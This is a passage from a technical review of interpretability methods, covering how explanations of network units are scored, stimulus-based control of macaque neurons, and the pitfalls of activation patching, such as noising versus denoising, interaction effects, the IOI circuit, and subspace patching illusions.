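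| DINOv3 | foundation model | 79.6 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | foundation model | 79.7 | 0.266 |
| SigLIP | foundation model | 71.4 | 0.253 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a network of matching size trained on labeled pictures. ViT-B also came first when the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that network had the lowest localizability, so asking people how confident they are is a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

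Localizability measures predictive accuracy, since the photograph is new and the heatmap shows where hiding parts of the photograph affects the feature. The last column of the table is a weaker measure, because a second network compared each description with crops from the same nine photographs the participant had just seen. For example, "clock" would score well for a curve detector whose top photographs all showed clocks.

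The researchers also conclude that a network's interpretability doesn't depend on how well it performs its tasks. Their evidence for this is weak, because they compared only six networks, and with so few a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. They did find a correlation of 0.91 between localizability and how concentrated a network's heatmaps are.

### Replacing the participants

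Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A computer model of visual similarity can replace the people in the same forced-choice test by comparing the new pictures with the references. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reran the human trials with one such model, LPIPS, and reported that its choices agreed with people's well enough to use it as a first approximation, particularly in early layers.

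Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, propose a test that needs no written explanation. A similarity model is used to find the odd one out among pictures, and a unit scores well if its most activating pictures look alike. A second version compares pictures across units to estimate how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. These scores measure how coherent the examples are, so they can't show which shared property activates a unit. For example, a unit whose most activating pictures are all clocks could score well whether it detects dials, rims or numerals.

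The similarity models are also imperfect substitutes for people. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), LPIPS was right on 46.2% of odd-one-out judgments and a newer model, DreamSim, on 50.5%. The general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 62.0%. So a low coherence score may mean that the similarity model missed what the pictures share.

For units in language models, another language model usually scores the explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two main systems. In OpenAI's, the scorer reads an explanation and predicts the unit's activation on each *token* (a word or part of a word), and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. EleutherAI's Delphi cut the cost about 150-fold by using open models and giving the scorer a simpler task, judging only whether a passage contains the feature. In another version, called fuzzing,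 the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

All of these tests are meant to measure predictive accuracy, but the test items can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages that didn't activate the feature and 1.9 in passages that did. A rule that used only the count of marks, and was given the number the software put in non-activating passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

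The prediction test had a similar flaw. About 91% of the activating passages had their strongest activation on the middle token, because the software had centered the passages that way. Always predicting activation on the middle token and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.732, again without using any explanation of the feature.

Chen didn't find that the language models relied on these clues. Neither of two models followed the number of marks, and removing the clue hardly changed the accuracy of the one Chen retested. So the rankings in published comparisons may well be right, but a high score alone is little evidence that an explanation is good. Chen also built a better test from passages cut at random places. In that test, a scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right explanation, and 0.013 when it was given another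 feature's.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the prediction test to pictures. Each picture was divided into 16 squares, and a model captioned each square. A language model then read the captions and activations for five pictures, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict the activations for ten more. In one configuration, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.35, and it fell to about zero when the captions were shuffled. This shows that the predictions depended on the captions, but it doesn't show that the explanation helped. A scorer with no explanation might also do better than chance by predicting activation wherever a caption mentions something striking. Shuffling the explanations between features, as Chen did, would test whether the explanations help.

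They also asked 16 people to explain two features and predict their activations. The language model scored higher than the average person on both. Across 14 pictures, people's scores and the model's correlated at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

### From predicting a response to controlling it

A description can also be tested on new pictures generated from it. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried this for neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V4. They used "digital twins", networks trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons. From 1.2 million photographs, they found the 15 with the highest predicted responses for each neuron, and for most neurons also the 15 with the lowest. A language model described what each set had in common. An image generator then drew new pictures from the descriptions,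 and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

The researchers rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the most effective version, and did the same to random photographs as a control. This table shows the share of neurons for which the best picture passed each threshold, measured against responses to natural photographs:

| Test | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
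|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but random photographs are an easier control to beat than pictures based on a similar neuron's description would be. A neuron described as "eye" might also be activated by pictures of eyes only because they contain glossy dark circles. Choosing the best picture shows only that some pictures matching the description activate the neuron, not that most do.

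The results measure how well a description predicts the extremes of a model neuron's range. They don't yet show that the new pictures can control a real neuron, because the monkeys never saw them. Lad and colleagues add that the twins, the language model and the image generator all learned from similar kinds of pictures, which could inflate their agreement.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded from neurons in face-selective regions of a macaque's brain and fitted two models to their responses to 800 photographs. One model used a standard ResNet-50, and the other used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes to its input. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

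The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, which the model predicted would raise or lower a neuron's firing by set amounts. The next day they showed the altered photographs to the same monkey. For the five most reliable recording sites, the correlation between intended and actual firing averaged 0.855 for the robust model and 0.470 for the standard one. In a second monkey the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The researchers also made "controversial" pictures, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the responses.

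Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) summarizes a follow-up with five macaques and ten networks, in which networks with this robust training also gave the best control.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear model to explain why equally good predictors differ so much in control. Suppose a neuron's response equals x₁, the amount of coarse structure in a picture, but the fitted model predicts x₁ + 2x₂, where x₂ is the amount of fine detail. If x₁ has a variance of 100 across natural photographs and x₂ has a variance of 1, the model still explains 96% of the variance in the neuron's response. But the most efficient way to raise the model's prediction is to change fine detail twice as much as coarse structure, which raises the neuron's response by only a fifth of the predicted amount.

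The graded pictures test causal control, which is more demanding than prediction on natural photographs, but they test a fitted model rather than an explanation in words. To the researchers looking at them, the altered pictures seemed to emphasize face contours for the robust model and fur-like texture for the standard one. Each step may have changed several properties together, so testing the explanation "this neuron detects face contours" would still require varying contours alone. The slope is also worth reporting because correlation does not measure scale. If firing rose by half the intended amount at every step, the correlation would still be 1.

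### Designing a fair test

A researcher who wants to know whether a unit detects dials or round objects should write down both explanations before anyone chooses the test pictures. The pictures should come from a different collection than the one that inspired the explanations. Testing on a random split of the same collection is less convincing, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a BERT neuron changed with the dataset.

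The pairs of pictures should cover the unit's whole range of activation and include both large and small differences. Plotting the proportion of correct choices against the size of the difference gives a psychometric function for the explanation. If the curve rises above the baseline only for the largest differences, the explanation describes only the extremes of the unit's range.

The two explanations will often make the same prediction, because most clocks are round. If they agree on 90% of the pairs and "dials" is always right, "round objects" still scores at least 90%. The researcher should therefore report results separately for the pairs where the explanations disagree, such as a square clock and a dinner plate, and include enough of those pairs to measure the difference.

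Other participants should see the same pairs without any explanation, to measure how well people can predict from the pictures alone. A third group should get the explanation of another unit, preferably a similar one such as a wheel detector. If this group predicts nearly as well as people given the original explanation, that explanation is too vague. An automated scorer needs the same controls, and should also be compared with simple rules like Chen's that use only how the software built the test.

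Testing many units requires a stricter significance threshold for each, just as testing many pixels does. For 1,000 units, Holm's method, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used when comparing networks, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, and relaxes the threshold slightly for each larger p-value. If guessing gives 50%, even a perfect explanation needs at least 15 answers, all correct, to meet the first threshold. If people score 60% without an explanation, it needs at least 20. Each answer should be about a different pair of pictures, because 20 people judging the same pair reveal little about how the explanation would do on other pairs.

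## How activation patching works and what its results establish

Activation patching tests whether a unit's response affects the network's output. An explanation can predict that response for every new picture without showing whether the rest of the network uses it. Most research on activation patching concerns transformer language models, where the usual experiment compares two prompts.

### The three runs

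Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". If the first is the clean input and the second the corrupted one, the experiment has three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
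3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the value saved in the first run.

If the answer in the third run shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", the inserted activation contains information that distinguishes the two prompts and that later layers can use. The experimenter then repeats the third run for other layers and other positions in the prompt.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while *MLP layers* process each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. An experimenter can patch the whole residual stream at one token, the output of one head, or something smaller, such as a neuron.

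The components that activation patching can find depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that process the person's identity. It misses components that only prepare the model to name a country, because their activations are much the same in both runs.

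### Noising and denoising

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called *denoising*, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run is called *noising*. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits that the results can differ completely:

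| The output requires | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | no effect | breaks the behavior |
| either A or B | restores the behavior | no effect |

If a circuit needs both A and B, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behavior because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, noising A alone doesn't disrupt the behavior because B is still clean. An experimenter who patches in only one direction could therefore wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant.

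Denoising a late component can restore the behavior without patching the earlier components it depends on, because its saved activation already includes their effects from the clean run. The result therefore doesn't show that the late component does the task alone.

### Measuring the effect

Researchers usually measure the output by the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. They often normalize it as

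score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If "Paris" minus "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is 6/8 = 0.75.

Probability is a less reliable measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, so measuring it may miss components that work against the correct answer. In one experiment in Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the correct answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. A harmful component could lower this average by at most 0.03, and one known harmful head went undetected.

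The logit difference has a weakness too, because it can rise even when a patch simply breaks the model. Suppose the damage leaves "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits. The logit difference then rises from −4 to 0 and the score is 0.5, although the patch restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Looking at the two logits separately helps expose this problem.

### The indirect-object circuit

Much of the evidence about patching comes from one task. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), the model is given an unfinished sentence like "After Mary and John reached the park, John handed a ball to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, does this. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of sentences, and the average logit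 difference was 3.56.

They found a *circuit*, a set of components responsible for a behavior, made up of 26 heads. Its main steps are:

- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John" and signal that the name has already appeared.
- **S-inhibition heads** pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John" (the S stands for "subject").
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

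Two *negative name mover* heads push against the correct name. Previous token heads and induction heads also help detect the repetition.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backward from the output with *path patching*, which changes what one component sends to a chosen later component but leaves its other effects alone. Ordinary patching can't separate these effects. If A affects the output both directly and through B, patching A changes both effects at once.

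They then replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they removed all the name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because *backup name movers* took over. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and compared the resulting logit differences. These stayed close for most sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit accounts for the model's normal performance much better than for its behavior after heads are removed.

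Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design a test with new sentences. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while adding another mention of "John" instead gave 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

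### Adding noise or swapping tokens

Some researchers create the corrupted run without a second prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens as they enter the model. The alternative is to swap a token for a similar one, such as one landmark for another.

Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting prompts with noise and with swapped tokens, and found that the two methods could identify different components. When they patched groups of MLP layers in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to locate factual knowledge, the peak patching effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens.

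Results for the IOI circuit suggest that noise disrupts the mechanism. On clean sentences, the name movers gave an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved the same way with the roles of the names reversed. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when the tokens were swapped.

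Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and noise doesn't always produce larger effects. They recommend swapping tokens whenever suitable ones exist, but the results still depend on which tokens are swapped. Changing only the second "John" revealed one of the three name movers, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method.

### When an effect depends on the rest of the network

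Noising and denoising can disagree even when a circuit doesn't fit a simple "both" or "either" pattern. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between their results is exactly the interaction effect between the activation of one component, M, and the state of the rest of the network. This is like the interaction between orientation and stripe width in a grid of gratings.

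Let a be the clean prompt and a' the corrupted one. Y(a) is the output on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a')) is the output on the clean prompt when M has its activation from the corrupted prompt. The interaction effect is

INT = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in both mixed runs. Then:

- Denoising gives Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') = 1 − 0 = 1.
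- Noising gives Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = 4 − 1 = 3.
- The interaction effect is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2.

The noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus INT. In this example, M contributes 1 in the corrupted context and 3 in the clean one, so neither number is its effect in general. If both mixed runs gave 4 instead, the denoising effect would be 4, the noising effect 0 and INT −4. This can occur in a circuit where either of two components is enough on its own.

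Interactions arise because patching one component leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged, and later layers combine the patched component with the rest nonlinearly. If later layers only added the two contributions, INT would be zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on INT that is proportional to how much the component changes between prompts, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how sharply the later layers curve. Similar prompts therefore tend to produce small interactions.

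When all the attention heads in GPT-2 small were ranked by noising and by denoising, the correlation between the two rankings varied with the task and the prompts. It was 0.996 for a subject-verb agreement task in which the prompts differed by one word, singular in one and plural in the other. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, it was 0.919 when the names were swapped but only 0.509 when three unrelated names replaced the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for IOI prompts with unrelated names was 0.15.

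Using only very similar prompts can hide parts of a mechanism. Ranking heads by noising would leave all the induction heads outside the top 26 when the names are swapped, but one of them ranks second when the names are replaced with three unrelated ones. Unrelated names reveal the heads that detect repetition because they remove the repetition altogether.

Denoising can also understate a head's importance. With unrelated names, it gives the duplicate token heads scores near zero, because restoring one of them has little effect while the rest of the network still processes a sentence without a repeated name. Noising can understate heads that denoising scores highly. One name mover ranks first by denoising, with an effect of 2.58, but an interaction of −2.28 reduces its noising effect to 0.29 and its rank to twelfth.

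Groups of heads also interact, in ways that adding up the scores of single heads wouldn't have predicted here. Disabling the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped when the circuit was intact but pushed toward the wrong name when it was disabled.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring interactions rather than trying to eliminate them. For one component, this requires only the two mixed runs and the ordinary runs on each prompt. A large INT indicates that the component's effect depends on context, but its sign doesn't identify the cause. For example, four backup heads had negative interactions, but disabling the name movers hardly changed the effects of three of them, so the negative sign alone doesn't show that a head substitutes for the name movers.

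### Mechanisms that fit the same patches

Patching two heads separately may fail to reveal how they work together, for a reason that Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain geometrically. Suppose the output of head A feeds into head B, and a single number describes each output. If the experimenter patches A, B recomputes its output as b = ma + c. If the experimenter patches B, A stays at its clean value a₀. All the states that these patches can reach lie on two lines, and the term

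g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both.

With a₀ = 0, m = 1 and c = 0, two hypotheses about the model's output, a + b and a + b + a(b − a), make the same predictions when only one head is patched. Patching A to 1 moves B to 1, and both predict 2. Patching B to 3 leaves A at 0, and both predict 3. Only *joint patching*, which sets both heads at once, can distinguish them. With A at 1 and B at 3, the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 6.

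The problem grows with the number of components. If every connection is a straight line like this one and the possible mechanisms are cubic polynomials, single patches can't detect 30% of the dimensions of the set of possible mechanisms when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. Curved connections help, because the states no longer lie on straight lines.

Activations in real models scatter around such lines, so single patches can usually distinguish the mechanisms to some extent. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger models, each with a pair of attention-layer outputs, and single patches could always distinguish the cubic mechanisms to some extent. But in 171 runs, the average square of g was more than ten times as large on the states reached by joint patches as on those reached by single patches. An interaction of this form would therefore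 be much easier to detect with joint patches. This doesn't show that the models contain such an interaction.

To look for one, they used a four-point test on pairs of S-inhibition and name mover heads in the IOI circuit:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Here u and v are replacement outputs for the S-inhibition head and the name mover, and 0 means that a head keeps its clean output. T has the same form as INT, but it compares two heads instead of one head and the rest of the network. T is zero if the name mover's effect stays the same when the S-inhibition head changes. Patching each head separately doesn't give Y(u, v) or Y(u, 0), because the name mover normally recomputes its output when the S-inhibition head is patched.

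In the median run, T was only 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, using the root mean square over the tested states. T was larger for some states, and its largest value within a run had a median of 17.4% across runs. A preregistered repeat with 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small effect in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the controls' values were too close to rounding error.

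This result gives some support for reusing a name mover's measured effect after a change in one S-inhibition head, but it covers only part of the relationship between the two heads. An S-inhibition head mainly changes where the name mover attends, and the test blocks that influence by fixing the name mover's output. The result is also compatible with the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found, which come from changing the whole prompt.

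The two extra interventions were necessary because the cubic model that Kadu and colleagues fitted to the single patches predicted T poorly. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, whereas predicting zero gave an error of 0.010.

### Activations that no input would produce

Joint patches can produce states that separate patches don't, but the model might never produce those states by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such activations *divergent*. Suppose two numbers describe each activation, and all of a model's natural activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle.

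Grant and colleagues found divergent activations with three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Some divergence is harmless, such as an unnatural value along a direction that later layers don't use.

Patching can mislead when it produces the expected answer through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which inputs of class A activate one of two hidden units, and inputs of class B activate neither. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activations for class B changed the network's answer to A. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, the change came entirely from a third hidden unit that no natural input activates.

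A patch can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produced answer A in one context and an unrelated answer, C, in another, although the second context wouldn't have produced C without the patch. Testing patches in many contexts makes such side effects easier to find but can't rule them out.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the intended properties. On an artificial task, this reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They warn that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that the patch avoids hidden mechanisms.

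### The dispute over subspace patching

Hidden mechanisms are the greatest concern in *subspace patching*, which replaces an activation only along chosen directions. Researchers often find these directions by training them to change the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can create an illusion by combining two unrelated directions. One varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output. The other could affect the output but is normally dormant, meaning it doesn't vary with the feature.

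For example, suppose an activation is (x₁, x₂) and the output depends only on x₂. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, so it produces the same output on both. The two activations differ by √2 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, so patching from A into B along this direction adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The output changes because the patch converts a difference in x₁ into a change in x₂.

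Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to represent the position of a name in the IOI task, although earlier work suggested the layer contributes very little. They found a similar effect for factual knowledge. They don't reject subspace patching altogether, and they give an example in the residual stream where other experiments supported the result.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. They also show that the proposed test for an illusion can reject a good explanation. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the patch still works. In Makelov and colleagues' example network, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0,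 2, 1), so the third unit determines the output. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. After the ignored part of the direction is removed, the same patch raises the output only to 1.8, so the correct unit fails the test.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from the IOI task weak. Patching the supposed position direction in the MLP layers made the model give the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

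The reply shows that the test is too strict, but it does not show that every successful direction is part of the model's normal mechanism. Patching the whole component distinguishes the two examples. In the first, replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) leaves the output unchanged. In the second, replacing (1, 0, 1) with (5, 0, 5) changes the output from 1 to 5. A direction is therefore suspect if patching it works much better than patching the whole component. It could still be one of two real influences that normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely in so many layers.

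### The case for patching

Despite these problems, patching lets researchers control a network's activations exactly, and path patching can limit the change to one connection. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over *ablation*, the older practice of replacing activations with zeros, because zero has no special meaning for most components. Ablation also removes everything an activation represents, while a well-chosen second prompt changes only one property.

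In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) defend patching from another input on the related ground that it sets a component only to values the component really takes. This is an advantage over zeros or random noise, but it applies to each component separately, so two natural values can still form an unnatural combination, as in the circle example.

The MIB benchmark also addresses the complaint that researchers choose prompts and measures to suit their own methods. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Every input has fixed *counterfactuals*, the alternative inputs that supply the patches, so competing methods are tested on the same pairs of inputs. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

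MIB scores a circuit C by its faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Since larger circuits usually have an advantage, MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. MIB then summarizes these scores in two ways. One summary favors methods that find components that help with the task. The other measures the distance from a score of 1, so a method can't improve its result by leaving out harmful components, such as the negative name movers, to make the circuit outperform the model.

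When Mueller and colleagues used the benchmark to test methods for locating a particular variable inside a model, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. A method that learns directions from examples of the desired change did best. Makelov and colleagues criticized this kind of subspace method, so its high score shows that it can control the output but not that it finds the model's normal mechanism.

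Using the same counterfactuals for every method makes the methods comparable, but the choice of counterfactuals also defines the task. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name with a random one turns indirect object identification (IOI) into a choice between the correct name and a random name. Since the ranking of attention heads can change greatly with the counterfactual prompt, a circuit that scores well with one set of counterfactuals may score poorly with another.

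## Comparing and combining stimulus design with activation patching

The counterfactual prompt affects a patching result so strongly because it is itself a stimulus, and an experimenter can choose it well or badly, like any picture. But patching and stimulus tests answer different questions and fail in different ways:

| | Parametric sweep | Reverse correlation | Counterfactual edit | Activation patching |
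|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | one or more drawn properties | every pixel, at random | one property of a real input | an internal activation |
| Causal question | Does the property drive the unit? | Which pixels drive the unit on average? | Would this response have differed without the property? | Does the unit drive the output? |
| Levels tested | as many as the experimenter draws | a continuous range | usually two | usually two |
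| Main confounds | properties that change with the parameter; unnatural pictures | correlated noise; nonlinear units | editing artifacts; unintended changes | all other differences between the two inputs; unnatural activations |
| Cost | one run per picture, often thousands | tens of thousands of runs for a rough map of a large picture | making and checking every edit | one run per component and pair of inputs, plus access to the activations |
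| What a null result can mean, besides "no effect" | another property had the wrong value | opposite effects canceled | another cue was enough | another component took over |

Patching many components of a large network takes a lot of computation. Attribution patching takes less because it estimates the effects of all components from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared it with real patching in two networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The estimated and real effects correlated at 0.946 in one network and 0.089 in the other, so it is worth checking the estimates on a sample of components first.

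### Two links in one chain

An experimenter needs both stimulus tests and patching to support the claim "the network detects clocks and uses them". Stimulus tests examine the link from input to unit, and patching examines the link from unit to output. Researchers have often found one link without the other.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can read the category of an object a person sees from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Similarly, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that, in a network trained on gene activity, the attention heads that best matched known relations between genes mattered less to the network's predictions than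 randomly chosen heads. In language models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features that responded to a concept in the input were relatively poor at steering the model's text toward it. Features selected for their effect on the output worked much better.

No published study seems to compare psychophysical stimuli and activation patching directly on the same units. The closest is probably *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. To test how the neurons responded to inputs, the study took 300 explanations that GPT-4 had scored highly and put phrases that fit each one into sentences. The neurons responded to 64% of the phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons.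 One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

The output-side test used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of selected neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their explanations did about as well as random neurons. Neurons selected because they responded strongly to the relevant words and weakly to others did far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the most selective responses accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

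In this study, measured responses predicted causal effects much better than written explanations did. The comparison somewhat favored the measured responses, since they came from the same inputs as the patching test. The result applies only to groups of hundreds of neurons, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior.

A unit can pass both tests without supporting the combined claim. Suppose a unit's response is 2 for a dial and 5 for spokes, and later layers react only when the response exceeds 4. A sweep shows that dials drive the unit. Patching in the activation from a picture of a spoked wheel changes the output, which shows that the unit drives the output. But a dial never affects the output through this unit, because a response of 2 is too weak. To support the combined claim, the experimenter has to patch in the same change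 in activation that the dial produces.

### When an intervention finds nothing

A null result is hard to interpret when several units carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes language-model units with readable functions, but disabling one barely changed the model's predictions. The paper's explanation is that training had spread each feature over many units. A better test would remove the feature's direction from all of them at once. Until someone runs that test, the unit could be either redundant or irrelevant.

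Patching and ablation can also give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some networks any one patch changes the answer but no single ablation does. For example, suppose the answer depends on whether the sum of two units is positive. Each unit is −0.5 on the prompt under test and +1 on the *donor*, the input that supplies the activation. Ablating one unit by setting it to zero leaves a sum of −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching one unit from the donor gives a sum of +0.5, so the answer changes.

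*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) points out that two interventions can both change the answer even if the explanation is wrong, so agreement between them isn't conclusive either.

### A pair of prompts is a two-level experiment

In a patching experiment, the clean and corrupted inputs are two stimuli, and the experimenter copies a unit's response to one of them (the donor) into the model's run on the other. Any difference between the inputs can contribute to the change in activation, including differences the experimenter didn't intend to test. Suppose a unit's activation is p·D + q·L, where D is 1 if the prompt mentions a clock and 0 otherwise, and L is the prompt's length in words. If only the donor mentions a clock and it is also three words longer, the patch changes the activation by p + 3q. A change in the output then shows that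 the activation matters, but not whether the clock or the length was responsible.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate patching on a vision transformer that classifies pictures of sounds. They copied activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner into the run on a recording of rain. Patching the output of one module in the first layer raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the model's answer. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third layer also changed the answer. This is good evidence that these modules carry information that affects the answer. But the two recordings probably differ in pitch, loudness and rhythm, so the experiment provides little evidence about which property of the sound the modules respond to.

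As with the clock photographs, more pairs don't help if two properties always change together, such as sentiment and topic in an example from Joshi and colleagues.

The pair also determines how large an effect appears. Wulff and Cangelosi altered robot instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general words, naming absent objects, reversing directions such as "left", and deleting the instruction. In the early layers of both networks, reversing directions had the largest estimated effects. In one network, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym. Someone who changed only the nouns might have concluded that instructions have little effect on this network.

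Patching between only two stimulus levels can also miss the effect entirely. Suppose a curve unit responds most to a radius of 30 pixels, and equally weakly to 10 and 90. Patching the unit's activation between pictures with radii of 10 and 90 would change nothing, although the unit is sharply tuned to radius.

### Controls for text

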